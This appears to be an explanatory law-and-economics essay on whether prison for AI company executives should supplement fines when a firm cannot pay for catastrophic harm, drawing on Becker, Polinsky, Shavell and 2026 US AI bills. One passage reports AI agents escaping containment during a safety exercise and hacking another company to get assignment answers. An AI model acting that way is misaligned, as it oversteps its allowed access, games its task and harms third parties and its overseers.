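# Imprisonment as a deterrent when corporate fines cannot match the harm

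## The argument for prison where fines run out

A company that harms outsiders usually pays damages to the people it has hurt or a fine to the state, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to take care. This works as long as the company can pay. A chemical release or a nuclear accident can do more damage than the company responsible is worth, and past that point a larger penalty doesn't make the company more careful, because it has nothing more to lose. Economists of law have asked since the 1960s when the threat of prison for the people in charge should replace the threat of a fine. In 2026, American legislators and commentators are asking the same question about the leaders of frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable AI systems.

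### What a company owes, and to whom

If a company stores fuel beside a town and a tank explodes, much of the loss falls on residents who are not its owners, workers or customers. This is called *harm to third parties*. The residents never had a chance to bargain for safer tanks or charge the company for the risk, so without some legal penalty the company has little financial reason to consider their losses.

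Damages and fines are *monetary sanctions*, which transfer money from one party to another. When a company pays a fine of 10 million dollars, the treasury gains that amount and society as a whole loses little. Prison is the chief *nonmonetary sanction*. Imprisoning the company's director for a year uses up guards' time, a cell and a year of the director's work, and nobody gains what the director loses. Economists therefore generally want the state to use fines to their limit before it turns to prison.

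The *expected sanction* for skipping a tank inspection is the penalty multiplied by the probability that a court imposes it. If courts impose a $10 million fine for one violation in ten, the expected sanction is $1 million, and a company that saves $2 million by skipping the inspection gains $1 million on average.

Whether the company must pay damages depends on the liability rule. Under *strict liability*, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so it must compensate the town for an explosion even if it inspected every tank on schedule. Under a *negligence rule*, it pays only if it took less than the required level of care, so it owes nothing if it kept to the inspection schedule but must pay for all the harm if it skipped the inspections.

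Under *limited liability*, a company's shareholders can lose what they invested but owe nothing more. Someone who bought 1,000 dollars of shares in the fuel company loses at most 1,000 dollars, even if the explosion does a billion dollars of damage and the company has only 50 million to pay for it. Such a company is *judgment-proof*, meaning it cannot pay everything it owes, and the residents bear the remaining 950 million.

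### Caps in statutes and caps in assets

Sometimes a fine is too small because a legislature set a low maximum, which it could raise. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI developers, allows a fine of up to 1 million dollars for a first violation. *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, from IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, reports that other state laws of this type cap total liability at 1 to 3 million dollars. It contrasts these caps with a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act of 2026, which would allow up to 1 million dollars per violation per day. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

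At the draft's rate, a violation that lasted a year would cost 365 million dollars, and it would have to last more than 270 years to cost 100 billion. Today's small AI fines don't justify prison by themselves, because legislators could multiply them many thousands of times before a company with 100 billion dollars could no longer pay them.

The other limit is the offender's wealth, since raising a fine beyond what the offender can pay adds no deterrence. Suppose an AI firm with 100 billion dollars in assets can spend 2 billion to cut the chance of a 5 trillion dollar catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The precaution would reduce the expected harm to society by 25 billion dollars. But because the firm can lose no more than its 100 billion, its own expected loss would fall by only 500 million, which is less than the precaution costs.

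Even if Congress set the fine at 5 trillion dollars, the firm would pay 100 billion at most, and the rest would add no real threat. The reason to look beyond money for a deterrent is the firm's shortage of assets, not the low ceilings on fines in present statutes.

### The proposals of 2026

The American proposals followed a run of incidents in which AI systems did things their makers had not intended. In one, more than a thousand AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment during a safety exercise at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to find answers for an assignment, Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to Senator Bernie Sanders's office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*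 (September 3, 2026), which announced his plan with Representative Greg Casar for a ban.

Their bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would put prison terms into federal AI law. The official summary from Bernie Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban developing or deploying such a system and pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. A person who violated or tried to circumvent the ban or the pause would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors liken to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what they call the "corporate death penalty", which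 Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders calls for global ban on AI superintelligence* explains as being forcibly shut down and legally dissolved.

This pair of penalties fits the problem of limited assets fairly well. Dissolving a company takes from its owners, at most, everything the company is worth, and limited liability shields the rest of their wealth. Dissolution is therefore about as severe as the largest fine the company could pay, and only the 20-year prison term is a stronger penalty. Sanders and Casar give different reasons. They say that the companies are losing control of their systems, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta promised to stop if safety fell behind but have done little to keep that promise.

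The offence in the bill is building a forbidden system, whether or not it ever hurts anyone, so a prosecutor would not have to wait for a catastrophe. That matters for the very worst cases, because there might be no functioning court afterwards.

The bill has not become law. When its sponsors unveiled it on September 23, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it, but said it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, which may improve its chances. But on December 4, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier AI bills, and the ban was not among them.

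The economist Dean Baker would start with existing laws. In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, Baker (2026) called criminal liability the simplest route to safer AI. Baker would welcome sensible regulation but does not trust the Trump administration to run it, and expects no useful prosecutions from the federal Justice Department. That leaves state prosecutors and civil suits. Baker argues that the risk of disaster would fall substantially if the heads of AI companies understood that their firms would be fully liable for any harm and that they themselves might spend much of their lives in prison. A revised version two days later, Baker's *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable* (2026), added the threat of massive fines and named Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI.

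Baker sets human extinction aside as far too unlikely and considers smaller disasters. An AI system might hack a city's traffic controls and cause fatal crashes, falsify trial data so that a dangerous drug wins approval, or scramble a bank's records beyond repair. A firm with 100 billion dollars could probably pay for the harm in most of these cases. So Baker's case for prison really depends on the executives' recklessness, not on fines running out. They know the product is dangerous and press on for profit, as a drunk driver knows the danger and drives anyway.

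The comparison with drunk driving leaves it unclear whether executives should face charges for merely running a risk. The law punishes a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone, but Baker's examples are all of executives whose systems have already done damage. Baker also names no offence, beyond the words "criminal negligence" in the subtitle. The proposal could take effect without a vote in Congress, but only after a disaster, and only if a state prosecutor can fit an existing crime to an executive's decisions.

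Most of the other proposals rely on financial liability rather than prison. In a separate article, Baker considered a very strong form of strict liability, which would make developers liable for any harm their technology does, even when a customer has misused it. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators have wanted to place a duty of care on AI firms, which is closer to a negligence rule. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

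A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes extending the idea to criminal law. OpenAI would be criminally liable for the intrusion at Hugging Face as though it had done the hacking itself. Where a crime requires intent, the AI's intent would count even if no human at the company shared it. But the defendant would be the company, which cannot be imprisoned, so a conviction would lead mostly to another fine, subject to the same limit as before.

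The SAFE AI Act is the most developed of the civil proposals. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, describes civil penalties for violations and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors released a full discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The attack on Hugging Face is a fair example of such an action.

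Liability of this sort can work well for any harm the developer can pay for. In a $5 trillion catastrophe, though, the firm in the running example would still have only $100 billion to lose. The emergency power does not have this weakness, because an order to halt a model works the same way however much money the developer has, provided that officials see the danger in time. As of early December 2026, the bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The halting orders would be available almost immediately after passage, but most other measures would wait 18 months.

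### The argument in five premises

Neither Baker nor the sponsors of the ban set out the full economic case for prison. Its conclusion is that the law should threaten someone at the firm with imprisonment because money alone cannot make the firm careful enough. The argument depends on all of the following premises.

1. **The harm can exceed all that the firm owns.** In the running example it is 50 times as large. Where the firm could pay, as it probably could after Baker's traffic crashes, an adequate fine or damages award would do the same work at less cost to society.

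2. **No one can readily enlarge the pool of money at risk.** The firm's assets are not the only money in the world. If the law could reach the private wealth of shareholders, or oblige the firm to insure itself for something near the full harm, a monetary sanction would regain much of its force.

3. **Someone who can go to prison controls the risk.** A chief executive who can approve or refuse the 2 billion dollars of safety spending fits this description. It fits less well if the danger comes out of hundreds of small decisions by engineers, none of whom could have prevented the outcome alone.

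4. **The prison threat is large enough, and likely enough, to outweigh the private gain.** The threat does not have to match a harm of 5 trillion dollars. It has to make the person in control prefer the precaution, which is a much lower bar, but that person may own shares worth billions if the firm moves fast. A maximum of 20 years means little to someone who thinks a conviction almost impossible.

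5. **Mistakes and side effects cost less than the safety gained.** Courts sometimes convict careful people. Executives who fear prison may also abandon useful work, or avoid writing down what they know about a danger.

The choice of offence affects several of these premises. If prosecutors can act only after a catastrophe, an executive can hope that none occurs, and the expected sanction falls with the probability of one. At a 1 percent chance of disaster, even certain imprisonment afterwards amounts to only a 1 percent risk of prison. An offence of building a forbidden system, as in the Sanders–Casar bill, applies whether or not a catastrophe follows. But it also means that people who have harmed no one can go to prison for up to 20 years, based on a judgment about what their system might have been able to do.

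## Why fines should be exhausted before prison is used

The five premises assume that the state fines first and imprisons only when the offender's money has run out. Jeremy Bentham argued for that order in the eighteenth century, and the economist Gary Becker gave it its modern form. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treated an offender as someone who weighs what they would gain from a crime against what they are likely to lose. On this view, the best penalties minimize society's total loss from crimes, from catching offenders and from punishing them.

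### Becker's case for fines

If catching offenders cost nothing, the best fine would equal the harm. If a discharge did 2 million dollars of damage, a factory that would gain 3 million from it would pay the fine and go ahead, leaving society 1 million better off, while a factory that would gain only 1 million would stop. When catching offenders costs money, the fine should cover that cost too.

Prison can discourage the same discharge, but at a much higher cost to society. Becker put American spending on "correction" in 1965 at about $1 billion, not counting what the prisoners lost. A fine can also compensate the victims, whereas imprisonment does not, and they must help pay for it. And a government needs to know less to set a fine well. It must know the harm and the cost of enforcement in either case, but to choose a prison term it must also know how strongly offenders respond to longer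 sentences, because punishing those who still offend is expensive.

Becker answered the complaint that fines let people buy crimes like any other good by arguing that a prison term is also a price. If stealing a car carries six months in jail, that is the price of the theft, measured in time instead of money. This won't satisfy anyone who thinks that some acts should not be for sale at any price. But the complaint matters much less in practice when the harm is very large, because nobody could afford to pay for a 5 trillion dollar catastrophe.

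Becker also made an exception for harms beyond the offender's resources, where the state has to add prison or some other penalty. He accepted the awkward result that two people could commit the same offence and only the poorer one go to prison. To keep such cases rare, he suggested letting offenders pay fines by instalments. A company would pay instalments out of future profits, so the 100 billion dollars in the running example should include the value of the firm's expected earnings as well as its cash and computers.

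### Fines and prison in one model

Becker's mathematics did not include a limit on what offenders can pay. Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, added one. In their model, a person knows what a harmful act would gain them and then decides whether to commit it. Call the gain g, and the chance that the state catches the offender p. An offender who is unlucky pays a fine f, which cannot exceed their wealth y, and serves x years in prison. The remaining quantity, a, is the *money equivalent of prison* for one year: the sum whose loss would be as bad, in the offender's own eyes, as serving the year. The person commits the act when

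g > p(f + ax)

or, in words, when the gain is larger than the expected sanction.

Suppose a person with $200,000 could gain $150,000 from an act that does $1 million of harm, and the state catches half of those who commit it. Even if the fine takes everything the person owns, the expected fine is only 0.5 × $200,000, or $100,000, so the act is still profitable. Removing the profit requires another $50,000 in expected sanctions. Because only half of offenders are caught, the prison term must be equivalent to a $100,000 fine. If the person would give up $50,000 to avoid a year in prison, two years is enough. The total penalty is then equivalent to $300,000, and the expected sanction is $150,000, equal to the gain.

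Suppose offenders consider a $100,000 fine with four years in prison as bad as a $200,000 fine with two years. The two sentences then deter the same people, but the one with the larger fine is better for everyone else. If the state spends $40,000 a year on each prisoner, replacing the four-year sentence with the two-year one saves the treasury $80,000 in prison costs and brings in another $100,000 in fines, while leaving the convict no worse off.

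Polinsky and Shavell's proof generalizes this swap. Whenever the state uses prison and the fine is still below the offender's wealth, it can shorten the prison term slightly and raise the fine by the money equivalent of the time removed. The sum f + ax stays the same, and so does everyone's decision about whether to offend. Society saves a + b for each year of imprisonment avoided, where b is what the state spends per year to keep a prisoner. The state can therefore always improve on a system that imprisons people who still have money left. The saving comes from those who offend despite the penalty, in this example anyone whose gain is above 150,000 dollars. It does not depend on sympathy for them, because they are indifferent between the two sentences and the treasury receives the whole benefit.

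The state can also close the gap by catching more offenders. If it caught three in four instead of one in two, a fine of 200,000 would amount to an expected penalty of 150,000, and nobody would need to go to prison. Whether hiring more inspectors costs less than imprisoning more offenders depends on the offence.

Polinsky and Shavell let the state choose p along with the penalties. They find that if it uses only fines, it should set the fine as high as offenders' wealth allows, save money on catching people, and accept some *underdeterrence*. This means that people take less care than they would at the level where one more unit of care costs as much as the expected harm it prevents. The offenders who are hardest to deter gain nearly as much as the harm they do, so deterring them is worth less than it costs. When prison is the only penalty, the best policy can also produce *overdeterrence*,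 or too much caution, because each additional person deterred is one fewer to imprison.

### Testing the limits of money on a large firm

Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, identified when fines fail to deter. The offender's assets, the chance of escaping punishment and the private gain from the act determine whether the necessary fine is more than the offender can pay. The expected harm determines how much it is worth spending to prevent the act. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, returned to these factors with the example of a person who has only a few hundred dollars, whom no fine could deter from even a modestly profitable crime. A leading AI company can pay a far larger fine than that person.

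In the running example, the firm would save 2 billion dollars by skipping the precaution, and its assets are worth 50 times that. If the state were certain to catch the firm, a fine slightly above 2 billion dollars would be enough to deter it.

A fine imposed only after a catastrophe cannot deter the firm, because the catastrophe is too unlikely. Skipping the precaution saves the firm 2 billion dollars and raises its chance of being fined by half a percentage point, so the fine would have to exceed 400 billion dollars to outweigh the saving. The firm has only 100 billion. Accidents that arise from lawful public activities are usually hard to hide, as Posner observed in *An Economic Theory of the Criminal Law* (1985), but a harm this rare has the same effect on the firm's calculation as a crime that goes undetected 199 times in 200.

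The state can avoid most of this problem by fining the omission itself, whether or not a catastrophe follows. As Shavell pointed out in 2003, such a fine need only match the expected harm, so the offender needs much less money to pay it. If an act has a 10 percent chance of doing 1,000 dollars of harm, the offender needs 100 dollars instead of 1,000. In the running example, the expected harm from skipping the precaution is 25 billion, a quarter of what the firm owns. A fine of that size would outweigh the saving if inspectors detected the omission more than 8 percent of the time. A fine of the firm's entire 100 billion would work at any detection rate above 2 percent.

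This is a serious challenge to the first premise of the argument for prison. Even though the harm is 50 times the firm's wealth, a fine could be enough if officials know what precaution is needed and can find out whether the firm took it. Those conditions can be hard to meet, because an authority that punishes a firm for skipping a precaution must estimate the probability of a harm that has not happened. For fuel tanks, it can use records of past leaks. For a new kind of AI system, there may be no such records, and the developer's own staff may disagree about the danger. But prison does not remove this difficulty. A prosecutor who charges an executive before any disaster has to prove the same omission, and one who waits for a disaster can bring charges only in the unlikely event that it happens.

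The private gain could also be much larger than 2 billion. Suppose the firm would earn 500 billion by rushing a system to market. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in their survey *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, assume for simplicity that an offender cannot use the gain to pay the fine, but they note that this will often be unrealistic. It is unrealistic here because the gain is money. A firm that began with 100 billion and earned 500 billion has 600 billion for the state to take, unless it has already paid the profits out to its shareholders. A fine of 600 billion would make the rush unprofitable if the state were certain to impose it. If the state had only an even chance of imposing it, the rush would still be profitable, because the expected fine would be 300 billion, which is less than the gain.

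The cost of prison is small compared with the expected harm. Suppose an executive would pay 50 million dollars to avoid each year in prison. A 20-year sentence would then cost the executive the equivalent of 1 billion dollars, and the state's own costs would add very little. If the threat of that sentence secured the precaution, it would prevent 25 billion dollars in expected harm. Fines should come first only because prison is expensive, so with a harm this large, a state that used prison before exhausting fines would waste far less than it would lose by leaving the decision-maker undeterred.

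### A threat that courts seldom carry out

Prison burdens society only when a judge sends someone there. In *The Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, Shavell (1987) therefore concluded that if courts had perfect information, they would never impose prison under the best system of penalties. The threat of punishment would deter everyone it could, and courts would not punish the rest.

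Shavell's 2003 text illustrates why with an act that does 100 of harm, when the heaviest sentence available is as bad for the offender as losing 50. People of type A would gain 500 from the act, so society is better off if they go ahead. Type B would gain 40 and type C would gain 70, both less than the harm. A court that could tell the types apart would leave the As alone and threaten the Bs with a sentence at least as bad as losing 40. The Bs would then refrain, so the court would never have to carry out the threat. It would not punish the Cs either, because no available sentence would stop them and punishing them would only add to society's losses.

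If the court can recognise an A but cannot distinguish a B from a C, it must threaten Bs and Cs with the same sentence. A sentence equivalent to a loss of 40 deters the Bs, but the Cs offend anyway and go to prison. A heavier sentence deters no one else and increases the loss to society, while a lighter one deters nobody. The court should therefore choose either 40 or no sentence, depending on how many Bs and Cs there are. Each B who is deterred saves society 60, the harm of 100 minus the B's gain of 40. Each C who is imprisoned reduces that benefit by the 40 the C suffers plus the state's expenses. If those expenses were 20 per prisoner, the threat would be worth making only if there were more Bs than Cs.

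An AI company leader who is sure of being acquitted, or sure that the system is safe, resembles a C. If nearly all leaders were like that, the model would imply no prison term for them, however much harm they might do. But the model leaves out the value of keeping a dangerous person away from the work, which is a separate reason for imprisonment. It also assumes that leaders' beliefs are fixed, when a few convictions might turn some Cs into Bs.

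Imperfect information also leads some people to give up acts that would have done more good than harm. In Shavell's example, a lost hiker stays out of an empty cabin with a telephone for fear of a burglary charge. Courts will also sometimes threaten too short a prison term because they underestimate what the offender stands to gain.

The results also bear on how a legislature should define the offence. Polinsky and Shavell explain in their survey that under strict liability, adding prison to a maximum fine is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents outweighs the cost of imprisoning everyone who still offends. Under a rule based on fault, such as negligence, the threat of prison is always worth adding when fines alone do not secure compliance, because people who comply are not imprisoned and the state spends nothing on prison. This assumes that courts judge fault correctly.

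A law that imprisoned the chief executive after any catastrophe, however careful the firm had been, would be the most expensive way to use prison. Existing law rarely imprisons people without proof of fault. The survey's example of a strict-liability crime that can carry a prison term is serving alcohol to underage customers.

### Hidden wealth and the cost of collecting

All this assumes that the state knows how much an offender owns. If it doesn't, a rich offender can plead poverty and pay a poor person's fine. Polinsky (2006), in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment When Wealth is Unobservable*, modelled this problem with two levels of wealth and found that the threat of prison can help the state collect. Suppose some offenders have 200,000 dollars and others have 1 million, but all claim to have 200,000. The state can let each offender choose between paying 1 million with no prison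 term and paying 200,000 with one. If a rich offender considers a year in prison as bad as losing 100,000 dollars, he will prefer to pay the 1 million when the prison term is longer than eight years.

Poor offenders can't pay the million, so they serve the prison term. If fines alone would be the best policy when the state can see offenders' wealth, then hidden wealth causes a loss, because the state may have to imprison the poor to make the rich pay. But if the best policy would combine fines and prison anyway, Polinsky found that hidden wealth causes no loss, because the state would choose the same penalties, which already lead richer offenders to pay more.

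A harm far beyond the firm's means normally calls for both penalties, so concealment is not a strong reason to abandon using fines before prison. It does suggest a narrower use for prison. A company that foresaw a ruinous judgment could move its assets to affiliates or pay them out to its owners. Posner lists fraudulently hiding assets from a creditor who has won in court among the acts that criminal law punishes because they would defeat other kinds of regulation. Prison for directors who hide a company's money would help the state collect fines, even if it never imprisoned anyone for the underlying harm.

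The 1984 model assumes that fines cost nothing to collect, but officials have to find an offender's assets and seize them. Replacing one year of prison with another 50,000 dollars of fine brings the treasury 50,000 dollars and saves it 40,000, so fines should still come first unless collecting the extra 50,000 costs more than 90,000. Very few fines can be that expensive to collect.

A fine that destroyed a large company might be an exception to the rule of exhausting fines before using prison. A firm worth 100 billion dollars as a working business might fetch 30 billion in a forced sale, so the state would destroy 70 billion of value to collect 30. Threatening an executive with prison could waste less than taking the last part of such a firm's wealth. But the state can avoid most of this waste by taking the company's shares and selling them to new owners who keep the business going, and the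 old owners still lose everything. The "corporate death penalty" in the Sanders–Casar bill dissolves the company and so gives up the value of a working business, though the sponsors want the work itself to stop and would not count that as a loss.

Large, improbable fines also harm people by exposing them to risk. Most people would rather lose 1,000 dollars for certain than face a 1 percent chance of losing 100,000, and nobody gains what they suffer from the gamble. Posner gave this as a reason not to treat such fines as harmless to society. Polinsky and Shavell agree in their survey that when people dislike risk, the best fine may be below the maximum, with more effort put into catching offenders. Yet in their 1984 article they argue that the state should still exhaust fines before it uses prison. The two positions are compatible because the state can raise the fine and shorten the prison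 term so that the offender is as badly off as before. A risk-averse offender may need a larger cut in the term to accept the same increase in the fine, but the state still ends up with more money and fewer prisoners.

### Posner and the rich offender

Posner took the preference for fines furthest, arguing in a 1980 article that courts should punish white-collar offenders with fines alone, because a fine deters them as well as prison does and costs society less. Another law professor replied in the same journal issue that fines are a poor way to deter crimes committed by organisations. Posner's 1985 article extended the idea to criminal law as a whole. It argued that criminal law exists mainly for people without much money, while private lawsuits deter the affluent.

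The argument starts from a formula for damages, D = L/p, where L is the harm and p is the chance that the wrongdoer has to pay. If a theft does $10,000 of harm and the thief escapes nine times in ten, damages must be $100,000 for the expected payment to equal the harm. Few thieves have $100,000, so the state turns to prison. It also maintains a police force to raise p, and punishes attempts and preparations to stop some crimes before they happen. The state needs none of these measures against someone who can pay D, and Posner saw no social gain in adding a criminal penalty.

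Posner's reasoning works well for a price-fixer who has 50 million dollars and made 5 million from the scheme. It does not rule out prison for the leaders of a company that risks causing a 5 trillion dollar catastrophe, because the company could not pay D any more than the thief could. In this argument, being affluent means being rich compared with the damages one might owe. A company with 100 billion dollars is affluent if its software corrupts a bank's records, but not if it causes a global disaster. Posner's principle therefore supports fines for most corporate wrongdoing and leaves room for prison in extreme cases.

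When fines cannot match the harm, prison deters more for its cost if the person in charge is rich, because the state pays for each year of imprisonment whoever serves it. Polinsky and Shavell assume that richer people give up more income when they go to prison and would therefore pay more to avoid it. If one person would pay 50,000 dollars to avoid each year in prison and another would pay 5 million, a two-year sentence threatens the richer person with the equivalent of a 10 million dollar loss. Threatening the poorer person with the same loss would take a sentence of 200 years, which is longer than anyone lives.

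Rich defendants may fear prison more than others do, but they may also face it less often. Becker noticed that people with high earnings have more reason to spend on lawyers and appeals when the penalty is prison, which lowers their chance of conviction. Someone who would lose 10 million from a two-year term would pay 1 million to cut the risk of conviction from 50 to 35 percent.

### Whose money has to run out

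In these models one person makes the choice, keeps the gain, pays the fine and serves the sentence. A company splits these roles. An executive decides whether to buy the precaution, the firm pays the fine, the shareholders bear most of the loss, and only a human being can go to prison. The rule that fines come first doesn't specify whose wealth the state must exhaust before using prison.

If the fines to be exhausted are the firm's, they can still replace prison time, but they must be much larger. Suppose an executive who owns 2 percent of the firm considers a year in prison as bad as losing 5 million dollars. A court that takes a year off the sentence must then raise the firm's fine by 250 million dollars to deter the executive equally. The fine is still only a transfer, so the exchange makes sense while the firm has money left. A fine on the firm hurts an executive with no shares only through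 lost pay or a lost job, and there may be no fine large enough to replace the year in prison.

Exhausting fines might also mean taking the executive's own fortune. Suppose the same executive has 1 billion dollars besides the 2 billion in shares. Skipping the precaution saves the firm 2 billion, and the executive's 2 percent share of that is 40 million. It also raises the chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point, and after a catastrophe the state takes everything the firm and the executive own. The executive's expected loss rises by 10 million on the shares and 5 million on the other wealth. Skipping the precaution therefore still gains the executive an expected 25 million dollars, even though the fines could not be any larger.

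The remaining source of money for fines is what shareholders hold outside the firm, which limited liability protects. For a penalty after the catastrophe to outweigh the 2 billion saving, the owners as a group would need to have 400 billion at stake, 300 billion more than the firm is worth. They may not have that much, and they may not be able to make the executive act on their fears, but legislators created limited liability and could change it. Applied strictly, Polinsky and Shavell's result implies that the state should try to reach that 300 billion before it imprisons anyone.

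## Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

The first premise in the argument for prison is that the harm a firm causes can exceed everything it owns. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of harm exactly like one that does $30,000, because they lose $30,000 either way. Because an electric utility with $100 million can't lose more than that, it might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

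### Too little care and too much risk

In Shavell's model, an injurer decides how much to spend on care. Call the spending x, the harm from an accident h, and the chance of an accident p(x), which falls as spending rises. Society does best when the injurer minimizes

x + p(x)h

or, in words, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But an injurer whose assets, y, are smaller than the harm has less to lose. If it cares only about its average costs, it minimizes

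x + p(x)y

When an injurer cannot pay for all the harm it causes, each dollar it spends on care saves it less than it saves society, so it spends too little on care. Shavell found that an injurer with very few assets takes no care, and that above a certain level of wealth, care rises with assets.

This is why the firm in the running example turns down a $2 billion precaution that would reduce expected harm to society by $25 billion but save the firm only $500 million. The firm would take the precaution if it had more than $400 billion to lose.

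That threshold is only 8 percent of the harm because the precaution prevents $12.50 of expected harm for every dollar spent. A firm facing a harm 50 times its assets will buy any precaution that prevents more than $50 of expected harm per dollar. If engineers could achieve the same reduction in risk for $400 million, the firm would pay for it. It would refuse at any price between $500 million and $25 billion, even though society would gain. So the first premise alone doesn't show that a firm will neglect a particular precaution. That also depends on what the precaution costs and how much it lowers the risk.

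The economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that a firm close to bankruptcy might even take too much care. Money spent on safety is money the firm would have lost anyway if an accident bankrupted it, so part of the cost falls on the victims. Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, replied that shareholders would pay out spare cash as dividends rather than leave it in the firm for victims to take, so every dollar spent on safety would cost them a full dollar. The dispute hardly matters for rare catastrophes. In the running example, the firm has a 0.5% chance of losing the $2 billion anyway, which lowers the effective cost of the precaution by only $10 million.

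A shortage of assets also affects whether firms engage in a dangerous activity at all. Suppose an AI firm could earn $20 billion by releasing a system that has a 1 percent chance of causing the $5 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $50 billion, so society is better off without the system if it brings no other benefits. But the firm's own expected loss is only $1 billion, so it releases the system.

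Such a firm also has little reason to buy insurance. If someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium pays for losses the victims would otherwise have borne. For the AI firm, a fair premium for full coverage would be $50 billion, of which $49 billion would pay for losses the firm would never bear. Shavell showed that a firm that cares only about average costs will never buy this coverage voluntarily, and that one that dislikes risk will buy it only if its assets are above a certain level. This is why compulsory insurance is a common proposal.

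### Why a negligence rule does better

Under strict liability, the $2 billion precaution only halves the firm's 1 percent chance of losing everything to a judgment. Under a negligence rule that requires the precaution, a firm that complies owes nothing even if the catastrophe happens, so complying removes that chance entirely.

A negligence rule halves the wealth at which the firm becomes careful, from $400 billion to $200 billion. A firm with $250 billion would take the precaution under negligence, because doing so would save it $2.5 billion, but not under strict liability, where it would save only $1.25 billion. The firm in the running example has only $100 billion, so it would save $1 billion under negligence and still refuse.

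Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, explain the advantage of a negligence rule in terms of subsidies. Bankruptcy subsidizes careless firms, because victims bear part of the harm. A negligence rule subsidizes careful firms, because victims bear all of the harm that happens despite proper care. The second subsidy at least partly offsets the first.

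Ramakrishnan (2026) uses this reasoning in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* to defend negligence as the main rule for AI developers. Ramakrishnan adds that negligence gives a company's lawyers a better argument for safety, because they can tell executives that following good practice may save the firm from ruin. Good practice offers no such protection under strict liability.

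One of Ramakrishnan's examples shows how limited the advantage can be. A developer with $5 billion and no safety program has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that does $200 billion of harm. A basic program costs $10 million and cuts the chance to 1 percent, an advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5 percent, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1 percent. The comprehensive program is best for society. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either the advanced or the comprehensive program.

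But if courts require the comprehensive program, the developer can spend $200 million to comply, or choose the basic program and face a 1 percent chance of losing $5 billion. The second option costs $60 million on average, so a developer that considers only its own money will be negligent. If courts accept the advanced program, the developer will comply, because doing so costs $50 million. In this example, the stricter standard would therefore produce less safety than the moderate one.

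The advantage of a negligence rule also shrinks if the catastrophe would destroy the company's business whatever a court decided. Customers and staff might leave even a careful developer, or the government might shut it down. As under strict liability, the developer would then lose its value in the half percent of cases where the catastrophe happens despite the precaution, and the threshold would go back up to $400 billion.

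Negligence does less than strict liability to discourage the activity itself. In the example of the $20 billion release, a firm that took the $2 billion precaution would owe nothing for the remaining $25 billion of expected harm. It would go ahead and make $18 billion, while society would lose $7 billion overall. Ramakrishnan is less worried about this because AI can also bring the public large benefits that developers can't charge for, and strict liability could discourage those too.

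### When care limits the size of the harm

The precaution in the running example makes a catastrophe less likely. Other precautions limit the damage when something goes wrong. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest found that a firm with limited assets takes this second kind of precaution either in full or not at all.

Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance of escaping its developer's control, whatever the developer does. A $200 million emergency shutdown system would limit the damage to $60 billion instead of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, a firm with $100 billion that bought the system would pay $200 million and face a 1 percent chance of owing $60 billion, for an average total of $800 million. Without the system, the firm would face a 1 percent chance of losing all $100 billion, or $1 billion on average, so it would buy the system.

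If the shutdown system could only limit the damage to $90 billion, the firm's average costs with it would be $1.1 billion, and the firm would rather risk bankruptcy than spend $200 million on a system that saves society about $49 billion. A system that limited the damage to $1 trillion would be worth nothing to the firm, because the damage would bankrupt it either way.

Ramakrishnan illustrates the same problem with a developer that has less than $1 trillion. It can release a model in a way that carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release.

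A negligence rule works much better for care that limits the size of the harm. If courts require the shutdown system, the firm will spend $200 million on it to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion, whether the system limits the damage to $90 billion or to $1 trillion. In frontier AI, shutdown systems, limits on what an agent can reach, and staged releases could all reduce the damage from a failure. They are often cheaper than reducing the chance of failure, but a court still has to know which of them to require.

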